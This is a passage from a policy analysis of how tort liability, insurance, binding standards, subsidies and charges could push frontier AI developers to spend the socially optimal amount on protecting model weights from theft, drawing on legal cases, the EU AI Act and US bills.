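In the main example, a theft costs the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and the developer spends $457 million on extra security. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate every victim in full, however careful it had been. A theft would then cost it $100 billion, so out of self-interest it would spend $1.99 billion on extra security, which is the social optimum. No official would need to know what security costs or how well it works. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues similarly in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI.

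Under the more common rule, negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case, requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree over whether to define negligence this way. Jurors usually hear a vaguer test. Under California's standard instructions, for example, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

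Suppose a developer rejects a $200 million measure that would have lowered the chance of theft by three percentage points. The measure would have prevented $2.7 billion of expected harm to outsiders, so rejecting it was negligent by Hand's test. A court that applied the test to every possible measure would require about $1.99 billion of spending. A developer that met this standard would owe no damages, and its spending and own expected loss would total $2.21 billion. If it kept spending only $457 million, its total would be $7.53 billion, so it would comply.

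In theory, both rules therefore lead to the same security budget. A 2.2% risk of theft remains, and the expected loss of about $2 billion falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

The result also depends on whose harm a court counts. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law protects people from purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. A hospital could claim for ruined equipment, but a café that lost customers while the hospital was closed probably couldn't. If courts recognised only $30 billion of the $90 billion, even strict liability would raise spending to only $1.16 billion. Courts could also make the developer pay too much, since they wouldn't subtract what other people gained from cheaper copies of the model.

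### Strangers, thieves and industry custom

A hospital doesn't need a contract with the developer to sue it. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) explains that under American law everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty covers how developers store their models. Product liability, which has stricter rules for defective goods, probably wouldn't apply to a stolen model, because the developer didn't sell or distribute it.

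A case about anthrax shows how the general duty might apply to weights. Robert Stevens, a Florida newspaper employee, died in 2001 after someone sent anthrax through the post. His widow sued the US government for failing to guard the anthrax at an army laboratory. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty to protect such material against theft and criminal use. The ruling didn't decide whether the laboratory had been careless, and the government later settled for $2.5 million.

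The developer could argue that the thief's crime was an intervening cause, meaning a later event that ends the developer's responsibility. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that modern courts tend to accept this defence only when the crime was unforeseeable. A developer that has published a plan for keeping out thieves would find it hard to claim that a theft was unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and states might disagree about AI as they do about guns, where some courts have shielded manufacturers from such lawsuits. A developer could also point out, according to RAND's tort study, that many of the feared harms have never happened.

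The hospital would also have to show that the developer's security was careless. Courts treat common industry practice as strong evidence of reasonable care, so a developer at SL3 could defend itself by showing that its rivals were no better. That defence can fail, as it did in 1932, when Hand's court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

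### Tracing an attack back to a theft

A developer's careless security may not have caused a theft, since a capable thief might have succeeded anyway. American courts normally require victims to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the theft. In the main example, a developer that spends $457 million has a 7.1% chance of theft, compared with 2.2% at the social optimum. Optimal security would therefore have prevented about two thirds of the thefts, which is more than half, so victims could win.

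But suppose the developer spends $870 million, which lowers the chance of theft to just under 4.5%. Slightly more than half of those thefts would have happened even with optimal security, so victims who had only statistical evidence would lose in court. The developer could stop there, even though the best amount for society is more than twice as much.

Courts sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan describes a ship's captain who didn't try to rescue a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed him missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the court still ordered full damages. Evidence of how the thief got in could also help, for example if the thief used an account the developer should have closed.

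It may be harder to prove that the attackers used the stolen model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. The developer's records wouldn't help, because they don't cover a thief's private copy. The developer could also argue that the attackers would have done the same damage with a free model, and that argument gets stronger as free models catch up.

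In the 1980 *Sindell* case, the California Supreme Court let women who had been harmed before birth by the drug DES recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market, even though the women couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. A court might similarly divide damages among developers whose models had been stolen. Victims would still have to show that the attackers used one of those models, which they could hardly do if the thefts were secret.

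### Losses that never reach a court

Nobody can sue over a theft that nobody discovers, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage a developer from looking for thefts, as may a duty to report them. Ramakrishnan warns that when a company investigates its own risks, it creates evidence that victims' lawyers can use against it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that don't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harmful incidents.

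Some losses would go uncompensated even if the theft became public. If a foreign intelligence service used stolen weights to read diplomatic messages, the victim country might lose an important advantage, but no citizen could sue for a share of that loss. Victims abroad might also be unable to bring their claims in American courts. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, an American court sent the victims' claims to India, where the company settled for $470 million.

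The next table shows how much security the developer in the main example would buy if it expected to pay only some of the external loss.

| Share of external loss the developer pays | Extra spending | Cost of the remaining shortfall to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.46 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 5% | $0.60 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 20% | $0.93 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 50% | $1.41 billion | $0.2 billion |
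| 100% | $1.99 billion | $0 |

Even partial liability can be useful. A developer that expected to pay for a fifth of the harm from stolen weights would still spend less than half the socially optimal amount on security, but that liability would remove more than 70% of the cost of underinvestment.

Courts could also raise damages to make up for losses that victims don't recover. If victims recover only 20% of the external loss, multiplying each award by five gives the developer the right incentive. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer on top of compensating the victim, should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. A multiplier could therefore make up for a 20% recovery rate but not a 1% rate, and a court would have to guess the rate.

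### Damages larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it owns. If a court could award damages above that amount, the company is judgment-proof, and the threat of those damages doesn't fully deter it.

In the earlier case, 98% of thefts do $10 billion of harm to outsiders and 2% do $4 trillion, for an average of about $90 billion. A developer worth $50 billion would have $40 billion left after its own loss from the theft. That would cover the damages from an ordinary theft, but only 1% of the damages from a catastrophic one. The next table compares this developer with one worth $1.42 trillion, as Anthropic was at the end of November 2026, assuming that victims win every case they should.

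| Developer's value | Average damages it could pay | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10.6 billion | $0.76 billion | $0.76 billion |
| $1.42 trillion | $38 billion | $1.30 billion | $1.99 billion |
| No limit | $90 billion | $1.99 billion | $1.99 billion |

Negligence works better for the trillion-dollar developer because companies that meet the standard of care owe nothing. Meeting the standard costs it $2.21 billion in spending and expected losses, while ignoring it would cost at least $2.85 billion. For the smaller developer, ignoring the standard costs only $1.78 billion, so it does not comply. In this example, developers worth less than about $530 billion would not meet the standard.

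Ramakrishnan makes this one of the main arguments for negligence over strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer that would go bankrupt either way gains nothing by making a catastrophe less severe. Under negligence, better precautions improve its chance of winning in court, which its lawyers can point out when asking managers for money. But a developer already facing ruin after one theft may take more risks to earn its way out. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also make directors personally liable in some cases, such as when the company failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted.

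### Weil's proposals for strict liability and punitive damages

Weil prefers strict liability, which would hold developers responsible for harm even if they were careful, with extra damages to make up for what a bankrupt company can't pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to using dynamite and keeping pet tigers. The law already applies strict liability to such abnormally dangerous activities.

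In Alaska in the 1970s, burglars broke into a company's explosives storage site and blew it up to hide the theft. The state's supreme court held the company strictly liable for damage to nearby buildings, despite the burglars' crime. Stolen weights are a harder case because the harm would occur away from where they were stored. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to extend strict liability to people who sell dangerous items that others then misuse, and that they are less likely to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it becomes common.

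Legislatures could decide whether developers are liable for harm done with stolen weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes caused by their models, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The summary covers weights that a developer releases but doesn't mention stolen ones. An earlier proposal, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), would make developers liable for damage above a certain threshold if they failed to secure their weights against intruders or insiders.

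Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful products. A model that teaches programming well will occasionally teach a criminal, and a developer that had to pay for every such crime might make the model less helpful to everyone. This argument is good for models on public sale but weaker for theft, because keeping the weights from thieves usually takes nothing away from customers. The exceptions are when security delays the next model, or when the developer keeps fewer copies of the weights and can't serve as many people.

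Strict liability would also make developers consider risks that a court might overlook. A jury may ask whether a data centre had good locks without asking whether the developer needed to keep the weights there. A developer that paid for every theft would have reason to consider both. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat an activity as negligent in itself if nobody can do it without unreasonable risk.

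Weil's second proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, addresses catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases, so that a developer pays for the risk of catastrophe while it still has the money. In the example with the trillion-dollar developer, $2.6 trillion of the damages from a catastrophe would go unpaid. Since 2% of thefts are catastrophes, the unpaid damages average about $52 billion per theft. Adding $53 billion to the damages for each ordinary theft would cover them. The developer would then pay $63 billion for a theft that did $10 billion of harm, and would again spend $1.99 billion on security.

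This would not work for the $50 billion developer, which couldn't pay $63 billion either. It also requires courts to estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened, and a small change in that estimate could change the amount owed by tens of billions of dollars. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law falls short of what the plan needs, so legislatures would probably have to act first.

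Some proposals would reduce liability instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers who join a private certification scheme from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. If that protection also covered misuse by thieves, the scheme's security standard would largely replace the threat of damages, so a weak standard could leave the public worse off.

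### Shavell's four tests

Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when the company knows more about the risk than the government does, when the company could pay for the harm, when victims are likely to sue, and when lawsuits cost less than a system of rules and inspections.

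Developers and governments each have some of the relevant knowledge. A developer knows much more than any official about its own networks and how much a security measure would slow its research. But intelligence agencies know more about which foreign states are trying to steal weights and how. RAND's tort study adds that a developer may dismiss a serious risk because of its own unusual views, in which case the threat of damages wouldn't influence it much.

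Regulation does better on the second and third tests, because even the richest developer couldn't pay for a $4 trillion catastrophe, and many thefts would never lead to a lawsuit. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ability to pay in an economic model of AI products, where regulation can control extreme risks better than liability.

Liability has only a small cost advantage over inspection here. It is usually cheaper because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. But there are only a few frontier developers to inspect. Even if inspecting five of them cost $50 million each per year, the total would be tiny compared with the losses in the main example. Lawsuits after a large attack could involve thousands of victims in dozens of states, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can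 take years or even decades.

By these tests, liability alone is a poor way to prevent thefts by states, because the effects of those thefts are often secret or too large to compensate. It works better against thefts by criminals, whose attacks have identifiable victims and are more likely to do damage that a large developer could pay for. Liability can also support regulation, since courts often treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence.

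### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurance would let a small developer pay damages beyond its own assets. Regular premiums would also make a remote risk harder for managers to ignore.

Suppose an insurer covered the whole $90 billion external loss in the main example and charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The premium would be about $6.4 billion for a developer that spent $457 million on security, but only $2 billion for one that spent $1.99 billion. The first developer would save $4.4 billion in premiums by spending another $1.5 billion on security. But if the insurer couldn't tell the two developers apart and charged both the same premium, an insured developer would have no more reason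 to protect its weights than if it had no liability.

Insurers would therefore need outside experts to inspect the developer's security, and developers might welcome them. According to the 2023 proposal for compulsory insurance, developers that release weights would hire good evaluators because less uncertainty would mean lower premiums. The lack of past thefts to learn from is the harder problem. If an insurer could only estimate the yearly chance of theft as between 1% and 10%, the fair premium for $90 billion of cover could be anywhere from $900 million to $9 billion.

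A single theft could also lead to thousands of claims at once. The reinsurer Munich Re put worldwide cyber insurance premiums at about $15 billion in 2024, so a $90 billion loss would equal six years of those premiums. Private insurers would probably cover far less than $90 billion. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that the insurance available should influence how much liability is reasonable to impose.

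Insurers are also reluctant to cover attacks by states. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, and some refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, but insurers had already begun writing clearer exclusions. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. Such a clause might not exclude a quiet theft of weights, but it could exclude the worst attacks a state later carried out with them.

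The American nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Together, the insurance and contributions provide more than $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that total. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

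A similar pool for AI could pay victims more than a single small developer could. Suppose five developers each promised to contribute up to $10 billion after a theft from any of them. Victims could draw on $50 billion, but the developer that lost the weights would pay only $10 billion of it. That payment and the developer's own $10 billion loss would together justify only $750 million of security spending. To encourage more spending, the pool could charge the careless developer a larger share or set yearly fees according to each member's security.

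Members would also have a reason to check on one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. AI developers that had to pay when another member's weights were stolen might accept similar inspections, although inspectors acting on their rivals' behalf would see how they protect their most valuable secrets.

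Weight theft would be harder to insure than reactor accidents. A reactor accident happens in a known place, and instruments can measure the radiation it releases. Even with an insurance pool for stolen weights, victims would have to show which model had hurt them. The Price-Anderson Act excludes claims arising from acts of war, so copying it exactly could leave victims without compensation if a state used stolen weights in a war.

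## Would required standards or public money close the gap?

Liability affects a developer only if someone discovers a theft and traces harm back to it. A government can act earlier, by requiring developers to protect their weights to a set standard or by paying for some of the protection. A requirement works even on a developer that would lose nothing in a theft, but officials have to choose a sensible standard and check that developers meet it. Developers would probably prefer public money, though part of it would pay for security they would have bought anyway.

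### What a binding standard changes

In the main example, the developer spends $457 million on extra security, but $1.99 billion would be best for society. A law requiring $1.99 billion worth of protection would close the gap directly. The requirement would be the same whether a theft would cost the company $10 billion or nothing.

However, the expected penalty for ignoring the law must exceed what the developer saves by ignoring it. Meeting the standard raises the developer's spending plus its own expected loss from $1.16 billion to $2.21 billion, so ignoring it saves about $1.05 billion. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine must exceed $2.1 billion. A ban on sales can be a stronger threat. Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months comes to about $120 million a day, so nine days without sales would cost a company of that size more than $1 billion in revenue.

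A standard that covers every competitor also removes the advantage of skipping security. In the earlier example of two developers in a race, both skipped the security programme, although each would have been $1 billion better off if both had adopted it. A law could make both adopt it, which would also halve the expected loss to outsiders. Developers might therefore support a law requiring security measures that none of them would adopt alone.

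Something similar happened in the American electricity industry, where one company's failure can cut off power to others. An industry group, NERC, ran voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. According to Mitch and colleagues, NERC asked Congress for help, and a 2005 law let NERC penalise companies.

### How a standard can go wrong

A regulator knows less than a developer about what security costs and how well it works, so it may set the wrong standard. In the main example, it has a lot of room for error. Any required spending between $0.46 billion and about $6.8 billion leaves society better off than no rule, because the first improvements prevent so much loss. But if free models had nearly caught up and a theft would cost outsiders only $10 billion, the upper limit would fall to $1.16 billion, and a rule that still required $1.99 billion would do more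 harm than good.

Regulators have to update a standard as models change, and they are often slow to do so. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. Some of the companies the guidance covered no longer found it relevant.

A standard can even reduce security. Gordon and colleagues show that if a company has a fixed security budget and spends it in the best way, any rule that forces it to reallocate money makes it less secure. If the developer in the example has to spend $100 million of its $457 million security budget on paperwork, its chance of theft rises from 7.1% to 8.2%, which adds about $1.2 billion to everyone's expected losses. A developer that can raise its budget would avoid this by paying for the paperwork separately. A company that spends its security budget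 badly may benefit from a rule if officials know which mistakes it is making.

How officials write the standard affects this risk. A prescriptive rule names the measures a company must take, which makes compliance easy to check but encourages companies to tick boxes. An outcome-based rule states the goal and lets the company choose the means. Under such a rule, a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building could put good locks on that building instead of fencing the whole campus. But inspectors must then judge whether each plan is good enough, and companies can use the freedom to spend too little. Judging plans would be easier in frontier AI than in most industries, because a regulator could study the handful of developers closely.

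Security requirements would be harder for small companies to fund. A $2 billion security programme would equal about 0.2% of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments but 40% of the money of a start-up that had raised $5 billion. Some small American firms have given up defence work because of its security rules, according to Mitch and colleagues. It makes more sense to base the requirement on how dangerous a model is than to exempt small developers, because a small developer's model could be just as useful to a criminal hacker. Small developers could then share the cost by renting space in the same secure data centre.

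Foreign rivals may not have to follow the rule. If only one of the two developers in the race has to adopt the programme, it loses $3 billion and its rival gains $4 billion, while the expected loss to outsiders falls by $9 billion. A government that cares only about its own citizens would still gain if their share of that $9 billion reduction exceeded its developer's $3 billion loss, unless it places a high value on its developer's lead. The benefit is smaller if thieves can take an equally good model from the foreign rival instead. A government can cover some foreign developers by applying its rule to everyone who sells in its market.

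### RAND's comparison of four approaches

For RAND's 2025 study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch and colleagues examined how American security schemes have worked for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors. Between January and March 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

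Case studies suggest that companies often fail to meet a standard when nobody checks. The US Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The Department of Health and Human Services found similar failures when it began auditing hospitals and insurers.

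Regulators also need enough staff. The health department's investigators were responsible for more than a million organisations, and the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. Delays in approving cloud services led some federal agencies to use unapproved ones.

From these cases, Mitch and colleagues developed four approaches for AI and rated each one.

| Approach | Who would have to meet the standard | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
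|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | High |

Under the first approach, Congress would give a regulator in the Commerce Department power over all developers of high-risk models. The strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would submit security plans and face regular audits, and government teams would try to break into their systems. The regulator could impose fines or halt training. In the study's example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million, rise by perhaps $5 million a day, and are capped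 at about 2% of yearly revenue. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, that cap would be just under $0.9 billion, less than the $1.05 billion the developer in the main example saves by ignoring the standard. The power to halt training would therefore matter more than the fines.

The second approach would make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. Under the third, an industry group would write a standard, hire outside auditors and publish the names of members that failed. The fourth would set no common requirement, but the government would share intelligence, help write technical standards and test developers' defences.

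The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on regulated companies' security to say which kind of scheme works best. They spoke to few current employees of AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during a change of administration. The ratings are also debatable. For instance, the table gives industry certification the best mark for limiting the burden on companies, but the study elsewhere describes that burden as moderate.

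The government-enforced standards, though labeled "high" security, would aim for roughly SL3 and SL4, so they might not stop a capable state's top-priority operations. Still, the order of the first and last approaches is plausible, because a legal duty on every developer should bring more protection than a scheme companies can ignore, provided the regulator has the staff to enforce it.

### The European Union's security duty

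The EU already has a binding requirement. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model that could cause large-scale harm must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could cause such harm. The duty covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, so it partly solves the problem of foreign rivals.

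The Act doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025, gives more detail. A company that signs the Code must set a security goal stating which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. The Code also lists measures such as keeping a register of every stored copy of the weights and encrypting each copy. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

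The required goal is similar to SL3, which covers criminals and insiders. The goal covers states only if the developer expects them to attack, though a frontier developer could hardly claim not to expect this. Anthropic says its current protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, so whether they meet the goal may depend on how strictly the Commission interprets "insiders".

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirement and show in some other way that their protection is adequate.

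The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes economic sense because stealing such a model adds little harm. But downloadable models are only a few months behind the frontier, so a model might become exempt within months of its release, unless the Commission compares dangerous abilities separately.

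Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The largest fine is 3% of a company's yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, 3% would be about $1.3 billion. The developer in the main example would comply because of that fine only if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was about 80% or more. The power to keep a model off the European market gives the Commission more leverage. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

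### American laws and bills

No US federal law sets a minimum level of security for model weights. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for assessing the hacking abilities of frontier models. Mills notes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026) that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

The government can still stop a company from offering a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models everywhere. They were unavailable for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp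 Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

The dispute was about safeguards against misuse, not theft of the weights, but it showed that the federal government can impose a penalty far larger than any fine in the state laws. A developer can't prepare for such a penalty unless it knows in advance what level of protection would satisfy the government, and a published standard would specify that level.

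Several proposals would go further than the executive order:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced in September 2026, would require developers to let the National Security Agency test powerful models before release. The tests would look for help with cyberattacks and weapons. They could show which weights most need protection, but not how well a developer protects them.
- The Great American AI Act would require audits of leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
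- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government sort models by hazard and set required safeguards for each level, as it does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

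The hazard levels come closest to what an economist would recommend, because they tie protection to the harm a model could do. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI and more than a dozen other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by the companies (ARI, 2026).

State laws are binding but less demanding. Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers and, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is the first state to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework from 2028, follow it and hire an auditor every year. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the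 developer, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

Auditors in Illinois will be able to read what the public can't, including passages like those Anthropic redacted from its August report. But the audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, and the law's rules on frameworks set no minimum level of security, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

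### Security as a condition of federal contracts

A government can require better security from its suppliers without regulating the whole industry. In the purchasing scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe, a developer whose model handled personnel records would need security between SL1 and SL3. One whose model handled Secret or Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5. The White House could set up the scheme through purchasing rules, without a new law.

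A developer will accept such terms only if the contracts are profitable enough. In the main example, it would need at least $1.05 billion in extra profit to raise its security to the social optimum. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. Even if one developer had received all that money as profit, it would have been less than a fifth of the amount needed. Federal spending on AI may grow, and a federal approval could attract other customers, but for now these contracts give the government little leverage.

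The condition also has to cover every copy of the weights. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can already sell models to federal agencies through approved cloud services without applying the same controls to the systems where they build the models. The agencies then have a safe service, but thieves can still take the weights from the developer's own network.

### Subsidies and tax credits

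A subsidy makes security cheaper for the developer, so more measures become worth buying. The next table shows what happens in the main example if the government pays a fixed share of all extra security spending.

| Share the government pays | Total extra spending on security | Cost to taxpayers | Cost of the remaining shortfall to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.46 billion | $0 | $3.3 billion |
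| 25% | $0.57 billion | $0.14 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $0.75 billion | $0.38 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 75% | $1.16 billion | $0.87 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 90% | $1.99 billion | $1.79 billion | $0 |

The government has to pay 90% of the developer's security costs to close the gap, because 90% of the harm from a theft falls on outsiders. Taxpayers then spend $1.79 billion to raise security spending by $1.53 billion. About $0.41 billion of the subsidy pays for protection that the developer would have bought anyway.

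Paying only for spending above $457 million would avoid this waste. But officials don't know what the developer would have spent without the subsidy, and the developer has a reason to understate it. The developer could also relabel ordinary expenses as security, such as the walls, locks and guards that a new data centre would have anyway.

A subsidy achieves nothing when a security measure already pays for itself. To avoid such cases, the government could ask developers which measures they had rejected and offer to pay part of their price. It would have to check the answers, since a developer could reject a profitable measure in the hope of getting a subsidy.

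Tax credits are simpler because developers claim them on their tax returns, so officials don't have to choose projects. Some of the money may still go to security that developers already planned to buy. An ordinary tax credit also does little for a developer that makes no taxable profit, which could include a start-up with dangerous models and little money for security. A refundable credit would help such a developer because the government pays it even to companies that owe no tax.

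Gordon and colleagues surveyed executives at American companies, who rated cost sharing, grants and tax incentives as the best ways to make their companies spend more on security. They rated priority for government contracts, technical assistance and information sharing much lower. The survey predates the current AI industry, and executives have an obvious reason to prefer cash. Still, the result fits the calculations above, in which a company spends more when security costs it less.

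### Charging developers that fall short

A charge can create the same incentive as a subsidy without using public money. Suppose the government set a security spending target of $1.99 billion and charged the developer 90 cents for every dollar it fell short. Each extra dollar spent on security would cost the developer only 10 cents on balance, as under the 90% subsidy. The developer would meet the target under either policy, but with the charge it would also pay the share that taxpayers cover under the subsidy.

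| | 90% subsidy | Charge of 90 cents per missing dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spending on security | $1.99 billion | $1.99 billion |
| Developer's spending and expected loss | $0.42 billion | $2.21 billion |
| Cost to taxpayers | $1.79 billion | $0 |

Without either policy, the developer's spending and expected loss total $1.16 billion. The subsidy therefore leaves the developer's shareholders about $740 million better off, which may be hard to defend when the company is worth more than a trillion dollars. In the long run, subsidies also make it cheaper to build models that are dangerous if stolen, so more companies may build them. A charge has the opposite effect, but it may also drive some developers to countries that don't impose one.

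A charge can be more flexible than a fixed standard. Suppose a second developer has much better security tools (*a* = 20 in the model), so that $0.95 billion of extra spending is enough for society. A strict rule would make it spend $1.99 billion and waste about $0.5 billion. Under the charge, it would spend only $0.95 billion and pay the government $0.93 billion for the shortfall. That payment transfers money to taxpayers without using up resources, though the developer might reasonably object to paying so much when it can protect its weights more efficiently.

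Ideally, officials would charge each developer according to the chance that its weights are stolen. If a theft would cost outsiders $90 billion, the charge would be $900 million for each percentage point of that chance. Both developers would then choose the right amount of security, and officials would not need to know what security costs them. But officials would still have to estimate the harm to outsiders, and nobody can measure a developer's chance of theft to within a few percentage points. Officials can measure security spending, but a developer can inflate it. They may therefore have to charge for what inspectors can see, such as missing controls or a failed break-in test, which would make the charge much like a fine for breaking a standard.

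### Research, testing and intelligence

Better security technology could help more than a bigger budget. If research raised *a* from 4 to 20 in the main example, the developer would spend less on security, but the chance of theft would still fall from 7.1% to 3.2%. Society would gain about $4.1 billion, more than it would gain from closing the security gap with the old technology. The developer would save only about $580 million, so it wouldn't pay $2 billion for the research, even though society would gain about twice that from its use at a single company.

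The case for public money is stronger for security research than for a general subsidy, because much of that research wouldn't happen otherwise. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government help develop tamper-resistant hardware for weights, ways to keep weights encrypted while a model runs, and devices that limit how fast data can leave a system. They compared 126 of RAND's recommended measures with existing security standards and found no formal standard for several, so a developer that wants to buy such protection has no agreed way to tell whether a product works.

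Government security testers can also use classified information about how foreign spies work, which developers can't buy, and they can spend longer on a test. One team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. The US government already offers such tests free to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and could extend the offer to AI developers. Some developers might refuse because they don't want officials to see their secrets or find flaws that lead to new regulation.

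Government intelligence sharing is cheap, but it may not be very useful. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical details that companies can get on their own, and too little about which states are seeking what. The second kind of information would help managers decide how much to spend on security.

Government help with checking staff could reduce the risk from insiders. A former programme for chemical plants compared workers' names with a terrorism watchlist and identified at least ten people with suspected links. For AI developers, a check for ties to foreign intelligence services would be more relevant. The government could run such checks without granting formal security clearances, so they could cover the foreign researchers that developers depend on. The checks would still raise privacy concerns, and the agency that handles clearances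 already has a backlog.

The executives surveyed by Gordon and colleagues had a low opinion of technical help and information sharing, but this is weak evidence against either. The survey asked what would make companies spend more, and good advice can make a company safer without more spending. Free help can replace something a developer would have paid for, such as a commercial test, so it adds most when it offers what companies can't buy.

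Congress has shown some interest in this approach. A bipartisan bill from October 2026 would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation and would bring companies together to discuss cyber defence, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). That guidance would do little to stop weight theft, but a similar effort could cover it.

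### Who should pay for defence against states?

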